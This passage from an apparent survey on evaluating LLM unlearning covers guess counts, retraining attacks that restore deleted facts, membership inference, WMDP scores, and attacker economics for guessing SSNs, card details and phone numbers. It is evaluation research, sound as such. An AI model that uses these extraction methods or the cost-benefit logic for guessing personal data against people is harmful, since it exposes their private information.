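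*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated the exercise with 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. It also penalised scores that fell for no good reason. Suppose retraining raises a score by 0.1 in the unlearned model and 0.4 in the reference model. The measure gets full marks for stability under the 2025 rule, but only 0.4 under the 2026 rule. The table shows some of the results.

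| Measure | Faithfulness, 2025 | Overall, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
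| Logit lens | – | – | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | – | – | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Neither study included a guess count. The closest measure is extraction strength, which did best in the 2025 study and was still the best measure based only on a model's output in the 2026 study. The tester gives the model more and more of the true answer, from the start, until it completes the rest correctly. The score is the share of the answer that the tester did not have to supply. An attacker would have to guess the supplied part, but extraction strength doesn't measure how hard that is, since a missing first token could be one of ten digits or one of thousands of surnames.

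Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score requires the weights of the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model. The tester runs the original model on a question and its answer, replaces the hidden state at one layer with the reference model's, and records how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall means the original model held something at that layer that the reference model lacks. The tester then repeats the swap with the unlearned model's hidden state. If the probability barely falls this time, the original model's later layers can still read the answer from that state. The score combines all the relevant layers and runs from 0 for an intact fact to 1 for an erased one.

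In one example, the deleted answer was "historical fiction". The logit lens, which reads tokens from the middle layers, gave an erasure score of 0.80, but the Unlearning Depth Score was 0.21. Unlearning had changed how the layers represented the answer without removing it. An attacker who built a candidate list with the logit lens, as Patil and colleagues did, might therefore have missed this fact.

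These rankings may not hold for other kinds of model. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared 13 measures on a model that handles images and text, but did not include extraction strength or any guess count. Two measures of word overlap scored highest overall, BLEU at 0.95 and ROUGE-L at 0.92. Their results also show that a composite score can be a poor guide to which deletion method works. Their combined measure of forgetting barely distinguished the original model, which had the facts (0.687), from the retrained one, which did not (0.696), while gradient ascent scored 0.774.

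We therefore don't know how guess counts would rank against other tests. The closest evidence comes from leak@k, where the gap between one original and one retrained model was widest at about 32 queries. Two models are far too few for a proper test, but Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450, so other researchers could run the comparison on those.

A guess count would probably lose points for stability because it measures the model as it is before retraining. The retraining test penalises any measure that gives a model a low score when more training can recover the facts. ROUGE scored only 0.20 on this part of the 2026 comparison, though it may have correctly described the models' replies before retraining.

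### Facts that come back

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether this restores deleted facts. They divided the deleted facts into five groups of 157, retrained the unlearned model on four, and asked it multiple-choice questions about the fifth. Unlearning had suppressed all five groups in the same way, so undoing it for four might also undo it for the fifth.

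This works as a test only if the facts are independent. If the attacker trains the model on the year a war began and the test asks when it ended, a correct answer may be a reasonable inference from the new training. Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of major events and exam questions from different subject areas. They also invented names and gave them random birth years, so that these facts were certain to be independent. When a model that had never seen these birth years was trained on four of the five groups, it scored at most 31.2 percent on the fifth, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

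For facts that Llama 3 8B learned in its original training, the attack recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three deletion methods: gradient ascent with an added objective to preserve other knowledge, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's hidden states when it processes unwanted material. Stronger unlearning didn't help much, since retraining brought back most of the deleted years even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25 percent.

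The 88 percent recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly, recovering 88 percent of that means an accuracy of 62 percent. If we subtract the 25 percent expected by chance from both accuracies, the attack still recovers about 81 percent of the original model's advantage over guessing.

The invented birth years were harder to recover. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, close to the result for a model that never knew them. The model had learned these facts in a short extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such learning is superficial and easy to reverse. Models learn the facts in TOFU this way too, so tests on TOFU, including those of leak@k, may make deletion look more thorough than it would be for facts from a model's original training.

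An attacker may be able to recover a deleted fact by retraining the model on only part of it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) trained a model to produce the name "Anthony Mark", unlearned it, and then retrained the model on text that contained only "Anthony". As the model became more likely to produce "Anthony" again, it also became more likely to produce "Mark" after it.

### When a retraining test misleads

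Retraining can also teach a model facts it never held. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. After they trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors, it answered questions about the others significantly more accurately. These fictional authors were supposed to be unrelated, but their profiles evidently share patterns that help a model guess. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

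They raise a similar objection to attacks that use an automatically optimised prompt. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. An earlier attack answered about 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions, and storing that many answers takes roughly 1,430 bits. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, though this doesn't show that it contained them. In one experiment, however, a prompt optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised another model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. So an attacker's "guess" can come from information that the test supplied.

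Conversely, a failed recovery does not prove deletion. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that retraining recovers nothing when the steps are very small and destroys the model when they are very large. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models resisted recovery only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. The model unlearned with RMU still worked, and it regained 27 percentage points of accuracy.

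Recovery also depends on the training data. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on a few examples related to the deleted material restored the knowledge fully, but training on unrelated examples did not. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports the same contrast for a single planted secret. After the paper's edit, one step of training on the secret itself brought it back, while fifty steps on background text did not. The one-step recovery is hard to interpret because the paper compares only the unedited model and several edited versions, so it doesn't show how fast a model that had never held the secret would learn it.

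Some deletions hold up better than others. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the deleted data and tracked extraction strength. One version of negative preference optimization stayed close to the reference model throughout. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly small retraining attack.

A tester can combine retraining with a guess count. Suppose a fact has 1,000 possible answers, and both the unlearned model and the reference model rank the true one 384th, so the unlearned model appears to leak nothing. The tester then trains both models on the same independent facts, after which the unlearned model ranks the answer third and the reference model still ranks it 384th. The difference is log₂(384/3), or 7 bits, which the original guess count missed. Training both models guards against the error that Feng, Xu and colleagues found, because any new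 information the training gave about the answer would improve the reference model's ranking too.

### Bits that are not guesses

Another approach is to look for traces of the deleted data in the model's hidden states. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a hidden state whether a text belonged to the deleted data. They compared the original model with the unlearned one and distinguished information present only in the original, which unlearning has removed, from information present in both, which they call residual knowledge.

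For Llama 8B on TOFU, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, negative preference optimization left 0.26 and RMU left 0.08. A model retrained without the data had 0.002. Across three model families, the measure also predicted the success of retraining attacks better than a strong membership inference test did, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 compared with 0.39 to 0.51.

These bits describe whether a text was in the deleted set, which is a yes-or-no question, so the total can never exceed 1 bit. Exposure describes the answer itself and can reach 13.3 bits for a four-digit code. The bits therefore cannot be converted into guesses, and a model with 0.41 bits of residual knowledge might reveal the whole code or none of it.

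The exact values are also doubtful. For a given original model, the removed and residual parts should add up to the same total for every deletion method, but for Llama they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 bits with RMU. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the values, since it was the same in all three model families.

Even so, RMU could rank first without removing facts. Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had suppressed, and they point out that classifiers trained on the hidden states of RMU models perform poorly even though other attacks succeed. RMU disturbs those states, so a simple classifier may fail to read information that remains in the weights. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a high value is a good reason to reject a deletion, but a low value is weak evidence that it worked.

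### Was the data used at all?

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it, while guess counts measure how easily an attacker can obtain a fact. If a person's phone number appears in two documents and the developer deletes one of them, a membership test may correctly find no sign of the deleted document even though the model still ranks the number first. Over-unlearning can also make it obvious that a deleted article was in the training data, even if nobody can reconstruct what it said.

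A membership test is appropriate when being in the data is itself sensitive, as with medical records. In other cases it can overstate or understate leakage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, explain that versions of the test that need little compute often mistake easily predicted texts for training data, which makes a successful deletion look like a failure. More accurate versions train extra models for each text, which can take more compute than the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. They also object to the yes-or-no result, because approximate unlearning can remove only part of a text's influence, so they instead give each text a score between 0 and 1.

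Tests of this kind can miss even a perfect deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models, leaving out single examples so that they knew each deletion was real. A test that used only the signals behind the model's predictions missed many of these deletions, and 7.8 percent of the examples became detectable only with richer signals from inside the model.

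In a simpler task with 256 combinations of colour and shape, they retrained a model without each combination in turn and sampled its output. Counting colours and shapes separately revealed none of the deletions, but counting the combinations in the same samples revealed all of them. A test may therefore show no change after unlearning because of how the tester summarised the output.

### What yes-or-no tests do well

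A yes-or-no test of TOFU's 400 deleted questions takes 400 replies, while Leak@k, with 200 replies per question, takes 80,000. The yes-or-no test also has no guess limit, sampling settings or candidate list to agree on, so two laboratories that use the same questions and scoring can compare their results directly.

Even where a guess number is hard to define, a tester can read one reply and judge whether it gives the deleted answer. For example, some TOFU questions ask about an author's writing style, and nobody can list every possible description in order of probability.

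If the model states the fact on the first attempt, the attacker's guess number is 1. This is strong evidence of a leak, and the tester only has to rule out that the reference model would have said the same. It is also the result that matters most to ordinary users, who ask a question once and are not trying to attack the model. Deeb and Roger likewise associate direct questions with unintentional leaks in regular use.

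The two best measures in the 2025 comparison, extraction strength and exact memorization, both check the model's most probable token at each step, so relying on greedy decoding does not always make a test weak. When a wrong early token hides the rest of an answer, supplying the first few tokens takes little compute and can reveal the leak before generating thousands of samples.

### Matching the test to the claim

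A developer who reports that a fact is "deleted" could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Suitable test | Leaks the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not state the fact when asked | A yes-or-no test with ordinary questions | Answers ranked just below the first |
| An attacker cannot guess the fact within k tries | Success within k guesses, compared with a reference model | Facts that return after retraining |
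| Further training does not restore the fact | Retraining on other, independent deleted facts, with a reference model as a control | Facts hidden in separate parts of the model, and attacks with better training settings |
| Nobody can tell that the data was used | Membership inference, compared with a reference model | Facts the model also learned from other data |

A model can pass a more demanding test and still fail a simpler one. For example, a model that resists retraining may still name a person's birthplace correctly because most people with that surname come from the same city.

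Deeb and Roger define a stronger standard for facts that cannot be guessed in this way, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. It requires that the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different if the true answer had been the other year. The mutual information between the weights and the answer is then zero, so an attacker who has only the weights can do no better than chance. An attack that succeeds on enough such facts can show that a model falls short of this standard, but failed attacks cannot prove that a model meets it, however many are tried.

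## When does a short list of guesses harm a person?

Suppose an unlearned model lists candidates for three deleted facts about a person: their cash card code, home address and medical diagnosis. The right answer is tenth on each list, so all three facts have a guess number of 10. The code is fairly safe if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong tries. But someone who wants to frighten the person can write to all ten addresses. A stranger probably can't find out which of the ten diagnoses is right, but might believe the first one. The danger depends on whether an attacker can check a guess, how much effort or risk each check involves, how many people the attacker can target and how much damage a right answer does.

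### When guessing pays

An attacker who wants money should make the next guess as long as

q × V > c

where q is the chance that the next candidate is right, given that all the earlier ones were wrong. V is what the right answer is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of checking one candidate. Guessing stops paying when q falls to c/V. If a check costs $0.50 and the right answer is worth $100, the threshold is 0.5 percent, or one chance in 200.

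The table applies this rule to an invented list of candidates.

| Position on the list | Chance of being right | Chance after earlier candidates fail | Expected gain from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $10.00 |
| 2 | 4% | 4.4% | $4.44 |
| 3 | 2% | 2.3% | $2.33 |
| 4 | 1% | 1.2% | $1.19 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.60% | $0.60 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.36% | $0.36 |

The attacker checks at most five candidates per target, because a sixth check would cost more than it would earn on average. This finds the answer for 17.5 percent of targets. On average, the checks cost about $2.20 per target and bring in $17.50. If each check cost $5, only the first candidate would be worth checking. If each cost a tenth of a cent, the attacker would continue until the chance that the next candidate was correct fell to one in 100,000.

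Testers can therefore use the rule to choose k when they measure success within k guesses. Here k is 5, unless a lockout stops the attacker sooner.

The rule accounts for only the next guess, which can mislead when all the candidates are equally likely. Suppose the attacker knows that a code is one of 300 equally likely candidates. The first guess has a 0.33 percent chance of being right, which is below the threshold. But each failure makes the remaining candidates more likely, and finding the code takes about 150 checks on average. Those checks cost $75, and the search is certain to earn $100. At these prices, a complete search is profitable on average for lists of almost 400 candidates, twice the rule's limit. A model that narrows a four-digit code from 10,000 possibilities to 300 has made the search profitable, even though no single candidate is likely.

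The number of possible victims matters because some of the attacker's costs are the same however many there are. In the table's example, the attacker earns about $15 per target after paying for the checks. If preparing the attack costs $10,000, the attack is profitable only with more than about 650 targets. An attacker with many possible targets can also skip people whose first candidate is unlikely to be right.

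V is the attacker's gain, which can be much smaller than the victim's loss, so the rule helps predict whether an attack will happen but not how much harm it will do. The rule also works best for thieves, since a stalker looking for one person may keep checking long after a thief would have stopped.

### Social Security numbers

The US government created the nine-digit Social Security number to track people's earnings. Lenders and other businesses later began to treat knowing the number as proof of identity. Acquisti and Gross (2009), in *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, showed that a person's state and date of birth narrow down the number considerably, because the government had assigned numbers in a regular order. They tested their predictions on more than half a million dead people, whose numbers were public.

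| Attempts per person | Complete numbers found, born 1973–1988 | Complete numbers found, born 1989–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 8.5% |

The predictions worked better for the younger group because most of its members had received their Social Security numbers shortly after birth. The first attempt got the first five digits right for 44 percent of that group. To check that the patterns also hold for living people, Acquisti and Gross predicted the numbers of 621 students from their social media profiles. They got the first five digits right for 6.3 percent of the students, about the rate expected from the earlier test for people of the same age and state.

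Ten times as many attempts find roughly ten times as many numbers, so for the younger group each attempt adds about 0.01 percentage points to the share found. If each check costs $0.50, guessing is profitable only if a number is worth more than about $5,000. But success rates vary widely between places. Ten attempts found about 5 percent of the numbers issued in Delaware in 1996, or about 0.5 percent per attempt, so guessing there would break even if a number were worth about $100.

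Guessing can become far more profitable when a check accepts partly wrong numbers. According to Acquisti and Gross, credit reporting agencies were known to accept inquiries in which only seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number were correct. By that standard, ten attempts could succeed for 9.2 percent of people with numbers issued after 1988, and for 29.1 percent in the 25 states with the fewest births. Each attempt is then worth making for a $100 prize, even though the attacker's predictions are no better than before. A tester who counts only exact matches may therefore underestimate the danger from a model that gets most of a deleted number right.

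Acquisti and Gross also estimated the cost of attacking one especially predictable group, 18-year-olds born in West Virginia. They calculated that an attacker could obtain about 4,000 usable identities within two hours, using rented computers that might cost as little as $1,000 a day, or 25 cents per identity. Nobody carried out the attack. The estimate assumes, among other things, that the attacker can find half of the birth dates and spreads the attempts over many services, so that each service sees only a few failures. Acquisti and Gross noted that no central system collected reports of these failures in real time.

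An attacker who can try thousands of people doesn't need a foolproof way to predict Social Security numbers. Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data* reported that a spokesman for the Social Security Administration replied, correctly, that there was no "foolproof" way to predict a number. The agency was already planning to assign new numbers at random, but this protects only people who receive their numbers afterwards.

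An unlearned model that correctly gives the first five digits of the Social Security numbers of 44 percent of Americans born between 1989 and 2003 may reveal nothing that couldn't be predicted from their birth details.

### Card details

*Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar weakness in online shopping. The payment pages of 400 leading merchants differed in the security checks they performed, so an attacker could spread guesses over many sites and use their responses to work out a card's missing details. The researchers concluded that the attack would be impractical if every site made the same checks.

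Finding the details took about four seconds, according to a summary of *Does the online card payment landscape unwittingly facilitate fraud?* (2017). In one test, 27 minutes passed between opening a money transfer account and collecting the cash in India, which left the bank little time to stop the payment. The researchers warned some of the sites. The figures describe the payment system at the time.

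A limit on guesses protects a secret only if it applies to the total across everyone who will check them. If 400 websites each allow ten attempts and don't share their counts, an attacker has 4,000 attempts. A tester who sets the limit at ten because each website allows ten would greatly underestimate the risk.

A good list is also less useful to an attacker who can check guesses quickly. If the attacker can test every possible value of a short code within seconds, a model that ranks the right code first saves only those few seconds, and deleting the code from the model gives the code's owner almost no protection. But nobody can test every possible value of a long card number, so a model that narrows them down may make an otherwise impossible attack practical.

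The damage from one correct guess also depends on whether the leaked fact can be changed. A bank can replace a leaked card number, but Acquisti and Gross point out that people can't change their Social Security numbers to avoid future fraud, so a single leak may harm someone for decades.

### Phone numbers and addresses

Anyone can check a phone number by calling it, and ten calls take a few minutes. Hayes and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker who extracts a number after several attempts may be able to exploit it just as well as one who gets it on the first. Patil and colleagues give the example of a phone number that appears among ten candidates, which they call "hardly a guarantee of privacy".

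A harasser may contact all ten candidates at once. Failed guesses then can't raise the probability of the remaining candidates, so each has to be worth contacting at its original probability. In the earlier example, the fifth candidate has a 0.5 percent chance when all ten are contacted at once, compared with 0.60 percent when the attacker checks them one at a time. The difference hardly matters for messages, which take almost no effort to send, but it could matter for visits to people's homes.

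Wrong guesses also harm people. If one of the ten numbers belongs to the intended victim, the other nine may belong to strangers who receive the same abuse. AttackSuccess@B is the share of facts whose true answer is among the B candidates, so this case counts as one success and the metric does not measure the harm to the strangers.

A chatbot can cause this kind of harm without any attacker:

- In 2025 a user asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number, according to OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025).
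- A Reddit user reported about a month of calls from strangers who wanted a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. Google's AI had apparently given them the number, according to Eileen Guo's article in Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (2026).
- A Spanish engineer received at least eight calls or messages meant for pharmacies and other businesses in three months. Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*.

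In these cases the callers wanted a business and did not ask for the victim's number. A tester who asks an unlearned model for a named person's number, however many times, could miss such a leak. To look for it, the tester would have to ask many unrelated questions and search the replies for the deleted number. Unlearning could help only if the number came from the training data, and the chatbot might instead have found it through a web search or invented a number that happens to belong to somebody.

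Home addresses are easier to misuse deliberately. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) discusses a test in which the technology site Futurism asked the chatbot Grok about 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least ten of them, in response to prompts as simple as a name followed by "address". When the first reply is often right, a longer list of guesses adds little danger.

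These results don't show that the model had memorised the addresses. A Gizmodo reporter described a similar experience in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), although both were old. According to RBC-Ukraine, ChatGPT had retrieved them from a 2016 US Federal Trade Commission document. Changing the model's weights would not have removed that document from the web.

### Facts that nobody can check

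Counting guesses can be almost useless for facts about health or sexuality. If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a person has a certain illness, two guesses always include the right one. A stranger usually can't check which guess is right, so the damage depends on whether people believe the model's answer. *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* notes that knowing someone's sexual orientation can lead to discrimination in some parts of the world. A false belief about a person's orientation can also lead to discrimination.

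Suppose a model's output lists 100 named job applicants as having a serious illness, and 30 of them do. An employer who believes the output may reject all 100. The output has exposed 30 people's secrets and spread a damaging falsehood about the other 70. A tester who counts only correct guesses would miss the harm to those 70. For such facts, testers should measure how often the model outputs a confident claim about someone and how often the claim is right, then compare both figures with those of a reference model.

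Replacing a deleted answer with a false one can increase the harm to a person. If an edit changes someone's real diagnosis to another illness, the model passes the yes-or-no test for the real diagnosis but spreads a false one. Replying "I don't know" is safer, as long as the refusals don't reveal whose data was deleted.

### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation does not cover anonymous data, so a developer may want to claim that a model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of European privacy regulators, set out how to judge such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by "probabilistic" extraction, or obtain it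 by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB calls a low enough likelihood "insignificant" but gives no figure.

Several parts of the opinion support using guess counts rather than a single yes-or-no test. If regulators must consider probabilistic extraction, a developer can hardly rely on one greedy reply. The standard also applies to every person, so a low average success rate is not enough. An attack that succeeds on 0.1 percent of 10,000 people still exposes ten of them.

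The EDPB also wants regulators to consider the attacker's likely costs, time and access, so a model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Developers should ideally document measures of how likely identification is, and success within k guesses could be one such measure. The opinion covers inaccurate personal data as well, which matters for false claims about health.

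In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and its agency for failing banks, the EU Court of Justice confirmed that a way of identifying people doesn't make data identifiable if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can therefore be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. By this reasoning, a model might be anonymous for a company that sees only its filtered replies, but not for someone who can inspect the weights.

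The EDPB applied the ruling in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft it adopted in July 2026. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the public could comment until 30 October. The draft contains four ideas relevant to guess counts.

Regulators should weigh the data's value to an attacker against the cost and effort of identifying someone and the risks the attacker takes. This is close to the stopping rule, with the chance of being caught also counted against the data's value. The EDPB separates this value from how sensitive the data is. For example, a person's hobby may be harmless information but still worth money to an advertiser.

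One way to test whether a conclusion about someone depends on their data is to remove their record, process the remaining data in the same way and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general. For a language model, this means comparing it with a reference model trained without that person's data.

The draft describes an organisation that tries to infer the salaries of all the employees of a large employer, but succeeds for only one person and can't tell which one. The EDPB does not regard this as an effective way to identify someone. For the same reason, a list of 20 candidates might be acceptable if nobody could check them, but it would be a much clearer problem if a phone call could reveal the right answer. The example doesn't cover an attacker who harasses everyone on the list.

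**Falling costs.** The EDPB expects AI, especially agents that carry out tasks by themselves, to reduce the time and money needed to identify people. If an agent cut the cost of a check from $0.50 to $0.05, the threshold for a $100 prize would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, and more guesses would be worth checking. A model that counts as anonymous today might therefore stop doing so in a few years. The EDPB recommends that organisations reassess the risk periodically.

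Neither EDPB document sets a number of guesses, and a tester would need further assumptions to calculate one from them. The tester would first have to estimate how many guesses are worth making, given a realistic attacker's costs and gains. A regulator would then have to decide what chance of success within that many guesses is "insignificant". Both numbers would vary between facts. Hayes and colleagues likewise decline to recommend a number of queries or a probability, because people may tolerate the extraction of a common phrase but not of personal information.

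Making data anonymous is also different from erasing it. The EDPB states that its 2026 draft doesn't interpret laws that require erasure. A developer who could show that the chance of extraction is insignificant would have a good argument that the model no longer holds the person's data. The draft doesn't settle whether that would satisfy someone who has demanded that the data be deleted.

### Has anyone misused extracted facts?

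There appears to be no publicly documented crime in which someone extracted a private fact from a language model's memory and used it against a person. The known cases of chatbots giving out private information do not involve a model that had supposedly deleted it. They show that chatbots can reveal accurate addresses and that misdirected calls can disturb people for weeks, but they do not show that attackers work through lists of guesses.

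The closest report of criminal activity, *‘AI gave me your number’* (Cuthbertson, 2026), describes criminals who exploit chatbots' mistakes about phone numbers through "poisoning", which means planting misleading material for an AI system to use. This differs from an extraction attack, which takes information out of the system.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A victim of fraud or harassment rarely learns where the attacker found a number, and a model's host may not notice a few ordinary-looking questions. Nobody can monitor what people do with weights they have downloaded.

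Attackers may also have little reason to use a model when other sources are cheaper. In 2009, Acquisti and Gross found a data broker that advertised personal addresses for almost every adult in the United States. If a broker sells an address for $1, extracting it from a model saves the attacker at most $1, however much the address is worth. If checking a guess costs $0.50, the next guess is then worth checking only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

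That argument doesn't apply to facts that are hard to find anywhere else. RBC-Ukraine reports that a chatbot gave out a number whose only known source was a forgotten, 11-year-old comment on Quora. In another case, Gemini gave out a researcher's private number, which she had provided when registering for a closed workshop. It's unclear whether the models had memorised these numbers or found them online. But if a person has removed a number from every public website, a model that still ranks it near the top of its guesses may be the easiest way left to find it.

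## Do guess counts say anything about dangerous know-how?

Developers also use unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge.

Dangerous know-how includes some short answers, such as the name of a material, but it usually also includes procedures with many steps and the judgement to notice when a step is going wrong. Two correct descriptions of a procedure may share few words, and a procedure can fail even if most of its description is correct. An attacker can check a phone number with a single call, but finding out whether a procedure works may take weeks in a laboratory.

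### A multiple-choice substitute

Many tests of such deletions use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. An early version had 4,157 questions. The counts in *ICCU* (2026) add up to 3,668 questions, more than half of them on cybersecurity.

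WMDP measures dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public list of dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. Li and colleagues removed sensitive material and asked instead about knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related to it. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They don't claim the reverse, because a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

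Accuracy on WMDP can fall to the level of guessing while the knowledge stays in the model's weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's hidden states as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Researchers still often treat the score as a direct measure of deletion. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026), for example, equates lower accuracy on WMDP with stronger forgetting.

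*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) rated 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. The paper's model scored 58 percent before unlearning. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the other 108 questions and left its accuracy on these 20 unchanged, it would score about 30 percent. A score of 25 percent may therefore mean that the model has lost harmless knowledge too.

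Other questions contain clues to their answers. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at 21 cybersecurity questions on which an attack had raised the accuracy of unlearned models. The right answer was the longest option for 52 percent of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the apparently recovered knowledge was only skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

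### Counting guesses among four options

An attacker who guesses at random among the four options of a WMDP question, with repeats allowed, has a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of picking the right one within eight guesses. An attacker who avoids repeats needs 2.5 guesses on average and never more than four. Exposure can't exceed log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The range of possible scores is therefore very small, which makes it hard to distinguish a model that knows the answers from one that doesn't.

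Leak@k, which records the most revealing of k sampled replies, has the same problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied it to WMDP's biology questions, using one copy of the open model Zephyr 7B unlearned with RMU and another with negative preference optimization (NPO). When sampling was highly random, the RMU model's leakage rose with the number of replies. In the multiple-choice version, a model that had forgotten everything and chose letters at random would also show rising leakage, reaching 90 percent within eight replies, so the rise is not evidence of remaining knowledge.

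The NPO model's score stayed at 26 percent however many replies the researchers sampled. Further replies added no right answers, as would happen if the model favoured the same letter every time. A single blind guess would score about the same, but repeated blind guesses would have raised the score quickly, so the flat score doesn't show that the deletion was perfect.

*REBEL* (2026) reports similar results for six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, tested on part of WMDP. Depending on the version, between 22 and 50 percent of the answers leaked within 10 replies, and between 24 and 66 percent within 1,000. For two of the versions, the extra 990 replies added no more than four percentage points. The paper uses 25 percent as the chance level, which is correct for one reply, but the chance level for ten is 94 percent, so an attacker guessing at random would have done better than with any of the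 six models. The leakage figures mostly reflect how much a model's choices vary from one reply to the next.

### Why NPO's score stayed flat

Reisizadeh and colleagues then added a fifth option to each question, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4 percent of the time, the RMU model 62.5 percent and the NPO model 94.2 percent. The four-option format had therefore forced the NPO model to pick answers it rarely picked when it could choose "I don't know".

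The models also answered in their own words, and a separate language model graded each reply from 1 (uninformative) to 3 (clearly supports the right answer). This version is closer to real use and can catch leaks that the multiple-choice version misses. In one case, the RMU model picked a wrong option, but its written reply contained part of the right answer.

The NPO model often wrote gibberish. Some replies had strings of symbols where the key words should have been, and one turned into a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance. Reisizadeh and colleagues count these replies as evidence that NPO removes the knowledge effectively, although they also call them a sign of over-unlearning. But a model that can't write a coherent sentence about biology can't explain a harmless procedure either, and its replies don't show whether the knowledge is gone.

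Feng, Xu and colleagues, who also used variants of Zephyr 7B, ranked the two methods the other way round. They measured how long a prompt has to be, relative to the answer, to make the model write the answer out, and found that dangerous knowledge was harder to extract after RMU than after NPO. The NPO models also tended to do worse on WMDP's chemistry questions, although nobody had tried to delete chemistry, while the RMU model scored close to the original model. The two studies may have applied NPO at different strengths, so neither ranking is settled.

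RMU also causes damage, which is easier to overlook. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports only modest changes on standard benchmarks after RMU removed the biology material. The model's average score fell from 7.8 to 4.5 on questions generated to expose gaps in its other knowledge. A tester who finds low leakage should check how well the model still answers ordinary questions in neighbouring subjects.

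### Five unknown steps

Suppose an attacker is unsure about all five steps of a procedure, and each step has four plausible options. If the attacker can test only the finished result, finding the right combination may take up to 4⁵, or 1,024, trials. If the attacker can test each step alone, it takes at most 4 × 5, or 20, trials.

Now the attacker has a model that puts the right option first 70 percent of the time, independently at each step, with the wrong options equally likely. Unlearning reduces this to 40 percent. The table shows how this affects an attacker who tries the most likely candidates first.

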